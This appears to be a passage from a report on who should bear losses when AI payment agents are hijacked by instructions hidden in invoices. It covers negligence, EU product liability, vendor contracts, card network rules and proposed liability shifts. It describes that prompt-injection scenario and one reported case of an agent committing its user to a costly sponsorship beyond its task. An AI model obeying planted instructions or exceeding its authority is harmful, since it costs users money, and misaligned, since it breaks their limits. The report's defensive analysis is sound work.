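If the provider bore every loss, though, the deployers would have no reason to buy filters and the clients no reason to keep lists. The result would be the last row of the table, which costs £50,000 more than filters and lists without training. The provider could require lists in its contracts, but some deployers would promise them and then leave them out, and the provider would usually find out only after a theft.

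### What the model provider can't see

A model provider receives the text that a deployer sends to the model, but it usually doesn't see the bank account, the spending limit or the code that checks the model's answer before any money moves. These can matter more to security than the model. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but some attacks succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen.

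This makes the risk hard to price. One client might ask an assistant to summarise a £900 invoice, while another asks an agent to pay it. With the training in the example but no filters or lists, the expected loss is nothing for the first request and 45p for the second. If the provider earns 1p for reading an invoice, it can't cover the second loss without charging the first client far too much.

A provider that bore the loss might forbid the use of its model for payments, or allow it only for deployers it has vetted. Vetting could do a lot of good, because the provider would act as a private inspector of the products built on its model. But it would take time and favour large deployers. A company could also evade the ban by sending invoices to the model without mentioning that it meant to pay them.

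### Proving that the model was to blame

After a theft, the model provider can blame the permissions the deployer granted, and the deployer can blame the model. Running the agent on the same invoice again may not settle the dispute. A claimant would also need to show that a better model would have resisted the attack.

Benchmarks offer some help with that. In the 14-model comparison described earlier, attacks succeeded 75.6% of the time against the weakest Gemini model and 4.8% of the time against Mythos Preview. If every attack that worked on Mythos Preview would also have worked on the Gemini model, about 94% of the attacks that worked on the Gemini model would have failed against Mythos Preview. A business that lost money through the weaker model could argue that a better one would very probably have prevented the loss.

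The same argument fails when both models are good. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. On the same assumption, Opus 5 would have resisted only about 23% of the attacks that succeeded against Mythos 5, well short of the "more likely than not" test usually applied in civil cases. A rule based on carelessness would therefore put pressure mainly on providers with weak models. Those providers can probably make the cheapest improvements, although a small model that is cheap to run may never match a large one.

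Old model versions cause another difficulty. If a provider releases a more resistant model in June and the deployer is still using the previous one in December, the provider can reasonably say that the deployer should have upgraded. The deployer may answer that the new model broke other parts of its product.

### Models that anyone can copy

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't see who uses a copy or for what, repair copies already downloaded, or cut off a careless deployer. A deployer can also retrain its copy, and may weaken the model's resistance to planted instructions without noticing.

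A company that publishes its model's weights would find it nearly impossible to price liability for every copy, since it may earn nothing from them. A responsible company might stop publishing weights, which would deprive researchers and small firms of models they can inspect. Other makers could not be made to pay because they are anonymous, insolvent or in a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment.

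Holding the deployer responsible makes more sense when it runs its own copy of the model. It can then retrain the model as well as redesign the product, so it has some of the defences of both provider and deployer. It can also choose a different model. Deployer liability does little for a user who downloads both the model and the agent and runs them at home, because that user is also the deployer.

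Open weights do have one advantage in a dispute. A provider can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but a copy of an open-weight model stays available for an expert to test years later.

### Negligence

Victims of a hijack who want an AI company to pay have to rely on general law. To win a negligence claim, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss.

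*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that foreseeability is hard to apply because a developer can't predict which wrong answer a model will give to a new input, and a user can't predict which steps an agent will take. Some scholars reply that courts should ask only whether failures of that general kind were foreseeable. This reply seems especially strong for hijacks. Providers publish how often prompt injection succeeds, and Google's payment protocol is designed on the assumption that nobody can rule it out, so a deployer could hardly claim that an attack was unforeseeable.

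Yao accepts that a general test can establish a duty, but doubts that a court can use it to decide how to divide the fault. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

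Nobody had hijacked that agent, but Yao's method would suit a hijack because it uses the log to find where the agent departed from its assigned task. In the invoice example, that is when hidden text replaced the supplier's bank details. Yao would then judge the developer by a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which covers checking actions against the user's limits, disclosing uncertainty, confirming important steps and keeping proper logs. Most of these are features of the product, not the model, so in practice the deployer would have to provide them.

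Under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. It can still dispute that it caused the loss, or argue that the victim was careless.

Courts may hold the user of an agent responsible for the agent's actions. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expect courts to ask whether the company or individual that deployed an agent authorised what it did, according to PYMNTS. In ordinary business use, the deployer could be the firm using the agent. The law firm Shumaker tells businesses that they remain responsible for whatever they delegate, and puts unauthorised actions caused by prompt injection first in its list of nine risks.

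### How might jurors divide the fault?

Juries in American negligence cases may have to divide fault by percentage. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people do this when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short scenarios: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

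Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last stage, participants learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money and could revise their answers using a live calculator.

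Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants did so in 97 of the 389 usable answers. They then handled the AI's share in very different ways. For example, three participants gave identical first answers about the manuscript but then handled the AI's share differently.

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
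|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. By contrast, 71 of the 97 answers (73%) moved some of it to the victim or the user. But many of those participants may only have scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, as the second participant did. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only answers that gave the victim or user more than a proportional increase, the figure fell to 26 of 95 (27%).

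The lower figure is the better evidence that people let AI companies off lightly, because scaling up is natural when one option disappears. The higher figure is still relevant to anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee.

In the experiment, the victim and the user were different people. When a payment agent is hijacked, they are usually the same person, so blame shifted to either role reduces that person's compensation. If a user lost $900 and a jury divided the fault as one of these three participants did, the company would owe $495, $423 or $270.

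Those sums assume that the court deducts the victim's share. In the few American states that keep the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing. Jurors who knew of a harsh rule seldom adjusted their answers to get round it, for instance by clearing the victim completely. Among participants who learned of a rule with a sharp cut-off, only 10 of 258 answers crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who were not told of the rule. The pooled results showed a shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour, with a margin of error running from almost zero to 7.6.

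The data-loss scenario is the most similar to the £900 invoice. In it, an AI system deleted a firm's files after the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups, and participants gave the victim 41% of the fault on average. A business that ignored advice to keep a list of approved payees might be given a similar share of the fault.

However, none of the scenarios involved a hijack, where jurors could also blame the criminal. The study also treated the deployer and the model provider as one company, on the grounds that two corporations can divide liability between them by contract. Participants worked alone from short descriptions, while real jurors hear lawyers and witnesses and then argue with each other.

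### Product liability and purely financial loss

A product liability claim can succeed without proof of carelessness if the victim shows that the product was defective and caused the harm. Nguyen and colleagues note that no American jurisdiction has enacted such a rule specifically for AI, but claimants are already trying to use the existing rule. Yao describes lawsuits against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over conversations that allegedly encouraged young users to harm themselves.

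Those cases concern physical harm. A hijacked payment causes a purely financial loss, and American courts generally don't let buyers recover that through product liability or ordinary negligence, expecting them to rely on the contract instead. The exceptions vary by state. English courts take a similar approach, except where the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's finances or for advice the claimant relied on.

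A deployer that deals directly with its customers is more likely to fall within an exception. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger C$650.88 in damages because a chatbot on its website had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A model provider that has never dealt with the victim would be much harder to hold liable in this way.

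The European Union's new Product Liability Directive appears well suited to cases involving hijacked agents. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective component, such as a model, can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, and the victim can claim the whole amount from either. Companies can't use their contract terms to exclude this liability.

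But the directive only compensates individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm: death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Its preamble rules out claims for purely economic loss. Even if the business that lost £900 were in the EU, its claim would fail on two grounds, because it is a company and it lost only money. A consumer whose agent sent €900 to a criminal would also have no claim, because she too lost only money. She might have one if the hijacked agent had deleted her family photographs instead, since the directive covers the loss of personal data.

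So the strictest law on AI products in Europe gives deployers and model providers almost no reason to prevent payment fraud. It might help indirectly, if a company improves its defences against prompt injection to protect people's data and the same defences protect their money. The law also covers commercial open-weight models. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for that product.

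National negligence laws can still cover financial loss, though the rules differ by country. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What the contracts provide

An agent's user has a contract with the deployer, which has one with the model provider. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) explains that a business buying an agent usually bears the risk of the agent's actions, unless the business negotiated hard. Vendors tend to provide the software "as is" and warn customers not to rely on its output, which for an agent includes its actions. The law firm's example is a wrongly authorised payment to a supplier.

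Even if a customer gets past that disclaimer, two other terms limit what it can recover. According to Clifford Chance, suppliers commonly exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap their total liability at the fees the customer paid. The stolen £900 looks like a direct loss, so the cap probably matters more. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, which long predate Dots, capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Under a cap like that, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of a $900 theft.

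Some suppliers go further and ask for an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover the supplier's losses if somebody else sues. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* collects examples, though PromptArmor sells security products and benefits from alarming its readers. Docker, which makes tools for software developers, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, whether or not the action was "authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable", and requires customers to defend it against third-party claims over an agent's actions. ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, disclaims liability for anything connected with an outside provider. A deployer could use a similar term to avoid liability for the model it uses.

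Under terms like these, the user bears the loss and can recover little from the deployer. If a court makes the deployer pay anyway, the deployer can recover little from the model provider. Losses therefore tend to stay with the party that has the least influence over the software.

Courts don't always enforce such terms. In a 1990s case involving St Albans council, English judges refused to apply a £100,000 cap in a supplier's standard contract after its faulty software had led the council to set a local tax too low. British law requires these caps to be reasonable when a business deals on the supplier's standard terms, and it doesn't let sellers exclude consumers' rights over the quality of digital products. But a customer would still have to show that the agent fell below an acceptable standard, which is difficult when every agent on the market can sometimes be fooled.

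Banks have softer terms for their own products. Colliander reports that Citi's rules for outside agents do not apply to the bank's own. A customer who loses money through Citi's assistant therefore doesn't face the same contractual obstacle as one who used an outside agent. This gives Citi more reason to secure the software it supplies.

Model providers have also accepted liability for one risk when customers demanded it. Since about 2023, several providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have promised to protect business customers from copyright claims over their models' output, because large customers were reluctant to use the models otherwise. A bank or a big accounting software company could insist on similar cover for hijacked payments, and a provider confident in its model might offer it to win business. A bakery paying a few pounds a month for an accounting agent lacks that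 bargaining power, so its protection depends on what larger customers obtain or what the law requires.

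## Can the loss be divided so that every party still takes care?

In theory, dividing the loss according to what each party did can give all of them a reason to take care. But someone has to find out what each party did, and that can cost more than the £900 in dispute.

### Four ways to divide £900

Suppose the loss from the fake invoice can fall on the business, the deployer, the model provider or the business's bank.

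A fixed split might charge each of them £225. Once someone has established that a criminal hijacked the agent, the parties have nothing left to dispute, and the business quickly gets £675 back. But because each party bears only a quarter of the loss, it will buy a precaution only if it prevents more than £4 of theft for every £1 it costs, which is the problem Holmström identified in teams. A fixed share still gives a party more reason to take care than paying nothing would, as the British banks that received scam money showed. Users would have less reason to take care than they do now, because they probably bear the whole loss at present.

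A court or ombudsman could instead divide the fault case by case. It could consider precautions that no list mentions, such as how fast the deployer reacted to earlier complaints. However, it would need evidence about the hidden text, the model, the bank's checks and the advice the business had received. If each of the four parties paid a specialist £150 an hour for three hours, they would spend £1,800 arguing over £900. Most businesses would give up, and the companies would know that. The method suits large attacks better, because if the same invoice fooled the agents of 1,000 clients, £1,800 would be £1.80 per claim.

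An ordered test, like Singapore's, checks one party's duties at a time and stops at the first failure. Suppose it starts with the deployer, which pays the full £900 if its product let an emailed invoice change a supplier's bank details. If the deployer met its duty, the investigator checks the bank and then the model provider. If none of them failed, the business bears the loss. This order gives the deployer a strong incentive to take care. The bank's incentive depends partly on how careful deployers are, because a careless bank pays nothing when the deployer was careless too.

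A liability shift assigns each party one stated safeguard and makes whoever lacks it pay for the loss. If several parties lack theirs, they can share the loss, so that none avoids paying just because it comes later in the order of liability.

The table assumes that a bank investigator costs £40 an hour and takes two hours to establish that a hijack occurred and one more to check safeguards.

| Design | Who has reason to take care | Who bears the residual loss | What someone must prove | Cost of a £900 dispute |
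|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | Everyone, weakly | Everyone, in fixed shares | That a hijack happened | £80 |
| Fault case by case | Everyone, if victims bring claims | Usually the business | The hijack, what each party did and what it should have done | £1,880 |
| Ordered test | Companies, for listed duties | The business | The hijack and the first failed duty | £120 |
| Liability shift | Everyone with a listed safeguard | Whoever the rule names | The hijack and who lacked a safeguard | £120 |

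### A liability shift for agents

No card network has adopted a liability shift for agents, according to Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. Suresh works for the payment processor Worldpay and argues on behalf of merchants, who would like someone else to bear more of the risk. A rule modelled on the one for chip cards would need records almost as simple as those that showed whether a terminal had read a chip. One version could look like this:

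| Party | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Ordinary code that stops anything the agent reads from changing a payee's bank details | A dated copy of the code, and a test invoice |
| Model provider | A pass in an outside hijacking test within the past six months, for the version in use | The tester's published result |
| Bank | A hold on an agent's first payment to a new payee until the owner confirms it through a channel the agent can't reach | The times of the hold and the confirmation |
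| User | A list of payees the agent may pay | Dated settings held by the bank or wallet |

The bank would refund the business within five business days, as under the British scam scheme, and then recover the money from any company that lacked its safeguard. Parties without their safeguards would share the loss equally. If every safeguard was in place, the deployer would pay, because it can spread the cost across its clients and is best able to improve on the checklist.

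If the £900 fraud succeeded only because the invoice could change the supplier's details, the deployer would pay £900. If the business had also let its agent pay anyone, the business and the deployer would each pay £450. If all the safeguards worked but the owner was fooled into confirming the criminal's account, the deployer would pay £900. That last result is generous to the owner, and in Britain the existing refund scheme would probably cover the loss instead.

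Requiring this many safeguards could waste money. In the earlier examples, approved-payee lists cost £500 a year, the deployer's filter £2,000 and the bank's checks £1,500. We leave out the model provider and assume that each precaution stops a fixed proportion of thefts, whatever else is in place.

| Precautions | Cost of care | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and filter | £2,500 | £1,800 | £4,300 |
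| Lists and bank checks | £2,000 | £900 | £2,900 |
| All three | £4,000 | £360 | £4,360 |

With lists and bank checks in place, the filter costs £2,000 and prevents only £540 of theft, so a law requiring it would waste £1,460 a year. If a liability shift instead treated the filter as the deployer's safeguard, the deployer could skip it and pay the remaining £900 of losses. The bank and the users would still take their precautions, because skipping them would cost the bank £2,250 and the users £900. A liability shift therefore makes parties pay for losses when they lack a safeguard but doesn't force them to buy it, which helps when the rule-maker isn't sure which safeguards are worthwhile.

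### Where a checklist could go wrong

Criminals will look for attacks that the listed safeguards don't stop. If code prevents an invoice from changing bank details, a criminal can pose as a new supplier and wait for the owner to approve the account. Zhang and Xu recommend reviewing standards for agents regularly and after serious new attacks. That should be easier than it was with chip cards, since nobody has to replace millions of terminals.

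The rule could also reward results, as European rules do when they let payment companies with low fraud rates skip some checks. A deployer whose clients lost very little to hijacks would count as having its safeguard, however it kept losses low. But a small deployer's rate would depend mostly on luck. If it handled £50,000 of payments, a single bad invoice that led to a £900 theft would give it a very high loss rate of £1.80 per £100.

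Companies may also aim to pass the test instead of preventing theft. The retailer Target said it had been certified as meeting the card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before hackers began stealing its customers' card numbers. A bank could satisfy the draft rule by sending owners so many confirmation requests that they stopped reading them.

Fixed testing costs favour large companies. If an outside test costs £20,000 a year, a deployer with 1,000 clients pays £20 per client, and one with a million clients pays 2p. Small companies may also wait longer for approval, as some merchants did for their chip terminals. Treating a company as compliant from the day it submits a complete application would avoid charging it for the assessor's delay, but would also give a company with an unsafe product some protection until the assessor decides.

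The hardest case is when a deployer knows its safeguard is failing. Suppose a researcher shows it an invoice that gets past the safeguard, and the deployer does nothing for a month. The rule could withdraw the deployer's protection seven days after it receives such a report, and an email would make that date easy to prove. Reports from outsiders would have to count as well as the deployer's own discoveries, because otherwise the deployer would have a reason not to test its product.

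### What the card networks have adopted

Visa has set duties for agents but has not made liability for fraud losses depend on them. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that Visa's public rulebook has explicitly covered agents since April 2026, months before Muse and Dots could make payments. The rulebook requires identity checks that meet Visa's specifications and the use of the token issued for the agent.

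According to Goodwin, the company that provides agent payments must register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep records. Complying probably protects the company from the network's fines, but not from its customers' claims. The threat of a fine gives the company some reason to comply, but unlike a liability shift, the fine doesn't automatically grow with the amount stolen.

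The loss first falls on the cardholder. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a start-up's newsletter, quotes a Visa rule that makes cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The quoted wording makes no exception for hijacked agents. Yet Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which presents research Visa commissioned, acknowledges that it isn't obvious who should be responsible when a malicious prompt redirects an agent's spending.

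Suresh is more reassuring about fraud, saying that the issuer generally bears the loss and the cardholder can still dispute the payment if the agent authenticates properly and the token is valid. A hijacked agent passes both checks. The issuer probably pays if it treats the hijack as fraud, but Visa's rule suggests that the cardholder pays if the issuer treats it as an agent exceeding its instructions. Nobody seems to have settled which description applies.

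Mastercard's position is even less clear. FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules. Mastercard instead sets conditions through programmes such as Agent Pay and its restricted tokens. Its public chargeback guide of May 2026 has no separate code for agent disputes, according to TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*. An issuer must therefore file a dispute over a hijacked agent under a category designed for something else.

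American Express has promised to bear some losses itself. It announced Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026. The terms it published that spring in *The next generation of commerce* describe cover it will offer in future, with full conditions to follow.

The cover applies to American credit cards issued by American Express. The agent must be registered and must send the company a record of the purchase that the cardholder approved. Eligible errors include purchases that differ from this record. The cardholder must first try to return the item where possible, and can then claim the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused. American Express may reject a claim if the instruction was too subjective to check, such as a request for the "best" product. It can also change the terms at any time.

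The terms don't mention hijacking. Suppose a cardholder approved a printer and a hijacked agent bought a $900 laptop for a criminal. The purchase doesn't match the record, so it appears to qualify regardless of what caused the error. American Express could reply that a criminal's attack is not an agent error, but the cardholder could then dispute the charge as fraud through the usual process, which remains available. A cardholder whose agent believed a false claim and bought an overpriced camera would have a weaker case, since the camera might match the approved description.

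This promise gives American Express a reason to register only agents that make few mistakes, and deployers a reason to record instructions clearly. American Express can make the promise fairly easily because it both issues these cards and runs their network. The early cost should also be small, since agents seem to have made few purchases so far. Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about agent purchases as actual transactions. Suresh points out that the promise covers the cardholder but doesn't settle what the merchant loses.

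EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical standard for chip cards, has set up a task force on payments by agents. For chip cards, a common standard was in place well before the American liability shift. A shared record of what an agent was allowed to do could similarly give networks a basis for assigning liability.

### Certified agents

Zhang and Xu's *Delegation Rights* proposes a different reward for good security. Banks and platforms could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was software, but they could still block an uncertified one. Certification would cover authorisation, auditability, data access, and procedures for handling prompt injection and other incidents. An agent certified to compare prices would not automatically be allowed to make payments.

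A deployer that large banks have shut out could gain far more from access to them than from avoiding an occasional £900 refund. It would therefore have a strong reason to get certified even if few hijacks were ever traced to it.

Banks could certify agents, since they know their own systems best, but some are building agents that would compete with the ones they assess. A government certifier would be more neutral but might react slowly to new attacks. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight where a platform competes with agents, though they say their model does not determine who should certify.

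One proposal would hold responsible whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Deployers would answer for actions beyond the user's authority, unsafe automation under their control and missing logs. Users would answer for knowingly overriding warnings, platforms for negligent basic security, and certifiers for grossly negligent reviews.

The £900 invoice payment was below the owner's £1,000 limit, so the deployer could argue that the agent stayed within its authority. If the deployer had also met every certification requirement, none of these categories clearly covers the loss. Zhang and Xu state that their model does not yield a unique liability rule.

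The proposed safeguards, which include extra user confirmation for irreversible transfers, could also remove much of an agent's usefulness. An instant bank transfer is hard to reverse, so under a strict reading the user would have to confirm every invoice the agent pays that way.

### Insurance and bonds

Shifting liability to the deployer does little if the deployer can't pay. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents should buy insurance or post a bond before certification.

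The deployer in the earlier example has £1.5 million in assets and a 1% yearly chance that one flaw costs its clients £4.5 million. Without insurance, it would not spend £10,000 a year on a safeguard that halved this chance. An insurer covering the whole loss would have to charge at least £45,000 a year without the safeguard and £22,500 with it. If insurance were compulsory and the insurer could verify the safeguard, spending the £10,000 would cut the deployer's premium by £22,500. The premium and safeguard together would then cost it £6.50 a year for each of its 5,000 clients.

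Insurers would find it hard to calculate that premium because so few thefts have been recorded. They would also face the risk that many deployers suffer losses at once. If 20 such deployers used the same model and one attack worked against all of them, the claims could reach £90 million. An insurer might therefore set a low limit on each policy, which would leave the worst attacks largely uncovered.

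Existing business insurance may not help. From January 2026, American insurers could use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mostly cover injury and damage to property, so they would seldom have covered a stolen £900 even without the exclusion. A business would more likely claim on a crime or cyber policy. Such policies often treat hacking differently from tricking an employee into paying, and a hijacked agent doesn't clearly fit either category.

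In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Whether it would cover a hijacked agent could depend on what performance the parties expected. If 2% of attacks succeed in published tests, a successful attack doesn't necessarily show that the agent performed worse than expected.

A bond is simpler because the money is available even if the deployer closes down. But a £500,000 bond would cover only 555 thefts of £900, and tying up that much money would keep some honest small companies out of the market.

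### Fines, shared data and logs

When two companies both lack a safeguard and split a £900 loss, each pays £450, which halves its incentive to comply. Holmström's result suggests a kind of fine that could make each pay the full £900 instead. The business would get its £900 back, and the other £900 would go to a third party, such as a fund for victims whose thefts nobody can trace. The extra money should not go to the business, because it could then profit from staging a hijack.

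Such a fine would give companies a reason to hide hijacks. Two careless companies would pay £1,800 between them if anyone reported the theft, but only £900 if they quietly refunded the business before anyone did. The regulator would have to penalise failure to report more heavily than the hijack.

Reports would be especially useful if companies shared them. If a criminal steals £900 from each of 100 businesses spread across 20 banks, each bank sees only five thefts on average. A shared register that recorded the agent, the model version and the receiving account could reveal the attack.

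Card networks are building some of the tools for this. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes separate identifiers for purchases by agents, which let banks apply different risk rules to them. In June, Visa (2026) also announced a registry of agents and a system for scoring them. Suresh wants to score agents on their chargebacks, returns and average order size. Merchants would find all three measures useful, but a score designed for merchants is a poor guide to security, since an agent that returns many unsuitable products may be serving its user well.

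Users also need records to make a claim. Zhang and Xu propose giving them logs showing what the agent did, when, under what authority and whether it needed extra confirmation. Visa requires companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days, according to TinyFish. By comparison, victims of British transfer scams have 13 months to claim. A user who discovered a theft after six months might find the confirmation already deleted.

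Keeping logs for longer would not be enough if they omit important facts. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* cites researchers from Splunk and Cisco who found that current log formats do not record how much authority the user gave the agent. A log might show that the agent paid £900 to a new account, but not whether the user had allowed new payees. A liability shift could address this by treating a deployer that can't produce a record of that authority as if it lacked its safeguard.

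### Who should write the rule?

Private contracts are the fastest way to allocate losses. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect within about three months of Muse's launch. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the stronger party usually writes it. Goodwin expects large merchants to shift the risk of disputed purchases to agent providers, while small merchants will rarely have the leverage to do so.

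Card networks can reach far more companies. Visa lists 14,500 financial institutions and 150 million merchant locations among its partners. It can update its rules without waiting for legislation and can exclude an agent that breaks them. But users and model providers have no direct vote on those rules. Networks earn more when agents make more payments, which gives them a reason to keep fraud low, but they could still place the remaining losses on whoever is least likely to leave, as Levitin warned.

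Their rules also cover only payments on their own networks. The £900 invoice was a bank transfer, so no card rule would cover it. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system that lets agents pay in stablecoins (cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady value) but gives customers no right to reverse a payment. Visa reports that x402 processed about $15 million in 109.6 million transactions between May 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 14 cents each. A single 14-cent dispute isn't worth investigating, but a hijacked agent could make thousands of such payments.

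| Rule-maker | Speed | Reach | Whose interests count most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contracts | Weeks or months | Only the parties that sign | The party that writes the terms |
| Card networks | Months for new rules; years if merchants need new equipment | Card payments, often across borders | The network and the members it most needs to keep |
| Legislators and regulators | Usually years | Any payment method or company within their jurisdiction | Voters and organised lobbies, in proportions that vary |

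Legislators are slower, but only they can override a bank's contract, cover every payment method and bind a model provider that has no contract with the victim. They also have to update laws written for simpler transactions. Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) notes that Visa's rules treat agent providers as intermediaries, while most consumer law assumes the merchant deals directly with the customer.

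A law could fix who refunds the customer first, who must prove what, and which rights no contract can remove. Payment networks and regulators could then update the list of safeguards as attacks change, while companies used contracts to divide the cost among themselves. Britain's scam reimbursement scheme already does part of this by fixing who refunds the victim and letting banks choose most of their own defences. Extending it to companies that deploy AI agents would probably need new legislation, since many never hold their customers' money and so fall outside the payment regulator's rules.
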